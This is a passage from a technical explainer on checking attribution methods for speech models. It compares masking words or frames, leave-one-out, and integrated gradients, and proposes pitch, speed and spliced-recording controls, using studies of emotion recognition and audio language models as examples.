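A fall also doesn't prove that the model relies on delivery, since strong noise makes the words hard to recognise. Changing the pitch can also obscure the words, because the Torchaudio function that Pastor and colleagues used shifts all frequencies together. A change of five semitones therefore moves the resonances that distinguish vowels by about a third. A researcher could keep only the altered commands that a speech recogniser still transcribes correctly. Altering only "bedroom" would show whether the delivery of that word matters, which altering the whole recording can't do.

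Word scores can miss cues that affect emotion predictions. An IEMOCAP speaker laughs while saying "It's really romantic", and the model correctly predicts *happy*. The highest word score is 0.24, for "really", but lowering the pitch reduced the probability of *happy* by 0.82 on average. Even a half-semitone shift reduced it from 0.95 to 0.33. That shift changes each frequency by only 3%, so the model may have been reacting to traces of the processing rather than to a less cheerful voice. Raising the pitch by the same amount would be a useful control. For "What am I gonna do, huh?", which the model labelled *sad*, no word scored above 0.20, but speeding up the recording reduced the probability of *sad* by 0.97.

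*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used natural differences in delivery instead of artificial ones. It tested five audio language models from 2025 on neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", that actors had spoken with different emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, naming the emotion correctly 34.9% of the time. Random answers in the same proportions as its own would have been right 12.8% of the time, so it made some use of the voice. Adding the neutral transcript lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 34.0% to 19.8%. For laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, every model did worse than always giving the most common answer.

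#### Changing the words and keeping the voice

The converse test keeps the voice and changes the words. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, applied it to a version of wav2vec 2.0 that rates how positive a speaker sounds (valence), how excited (arousal) and how much in control (dominance). They transcribed podcast recordings automatically and had a synthetic voice read the transcripts without emotion. They then measured agreement with human ratings of the original recordings, where 1 is perfect:

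| Speech | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.634 | 0.745 | 0.635 |
| Same words in a neutral synthetic voice | 0.386 | 0.041 | 0.048 |

The model kept more than half of its agreement on valence, although the transcripts had a word error rate of about 35%. It therefore gets much of its information about valence from the words, but almost none about arousal and dominance. Sentences with a negative word such as "dreadful" got an average valence of 0.395, compared with 0.565 for those with a neutral word. In the same recording, a high IG score on "dreadful" could therefore reflect the word itself when the model predicts valence, and how it was spoken when the model predicts arousal.

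For the voice assistant, both kinds of test could use spliced recordings. A researcher would replace the original "bedroom" with each of the following and record how far the probability of *bedroom* falls:

| Replacement | What the fall measures |
|---|---|
| "bedroom" from another recording of the same speaker | The effect of splicing and of ordinary variation |
| "bedroom" from the same speaker in an angry tone | The effect of delivery |
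| "bedroom" from another speaker | The effect of the voice |
| "kitchen" from the same speaker | The effect of the word |

If the model relies on which word was spoken, only "kitchen" should lower the probability much more than the first replacement does. In a model that identifies speakers, changing the speaker should have the largest effect. The test would need several recordings of each kind, because any single recording of "kitchen" also differs from the original in pitch and length.

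### Compared with integrated gradients

Masking is usually cheaper for a short command. The table counts what each method needs to explain one label, with IG using 50 steps:

| Parts to score | Leave-one-out | Every combination | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 6 runs | 32 runs | 50 gradients |
| 20 words | 21 runs | about 1 million runs | 50 gradients |
| 112 frames | 113 runs | about 5 × 10³³ runs | 50 gradients |

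A gradient takes roughly as long as three ordinary runs. One masked run also gives the probabilities for all three of the assistant's labels, whereas IG needs separate gradients for each label, or 150 in total. IG gains the advantage as the parts get smaller, because its computing time doesn't depend on how many there are.

Masking takes a lot of computing time at fine levels of detail. In the cross-attention study, SPES took about 27 hours to process about three hours of English speech with the smallest model, or 9 seconds of computing per second of speech. With the largest model, it took six to eight days. The earlier estimate for IG on Whisper-large-v3 was 15 seconds per second of speech. The models and hardware differ, so neither method is clearly faster at this level of detail.

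Masking also works where gradients are unavailable. Companies that offer a model only as an online service do not normally provide gradients, and IG can't carry scores back through a step that turns speech into discrete tokens or a written transcript. In either case, a researcher can still silence a word in the input audio and check how the final output changes. If the service returns only text, though, leave-one-out shows whether the answer changed but not how close it came to changing.

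Both approaches have the problem of what to put in place of missing speech. LIME and Shapley values even include recordings in which all but one word is silenced. SPES reduces the problem by filling gaps with the recording's average energy, since its models were trained on data with similar gaps. Leave-one-out depends on only one unfamiliar recording per word, whereas IG depends on a path of them. A researcher can also easily repeat leave-one-out with noise or another word in the gap.

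Silencing whole words also gave more repeatable rankings than IG in Shen and colleagues' retrained models, but IG's finer time resolution is still useful for forming hypotheses. Fucci and colleagues argue in *Explainability for Speech Models* that choosing words as the units in advance can bias an explanation towards human expectations. If a model recognises *bedroom* only by "bed", because "room" also occurs in "washroom", silencing the whole word gives a high score but doesn't show that only the first syllable mattered. IG's frame scores might show a peak on that syllable, which could then be tested with two more runs, one silencing "bed" and the other "room".
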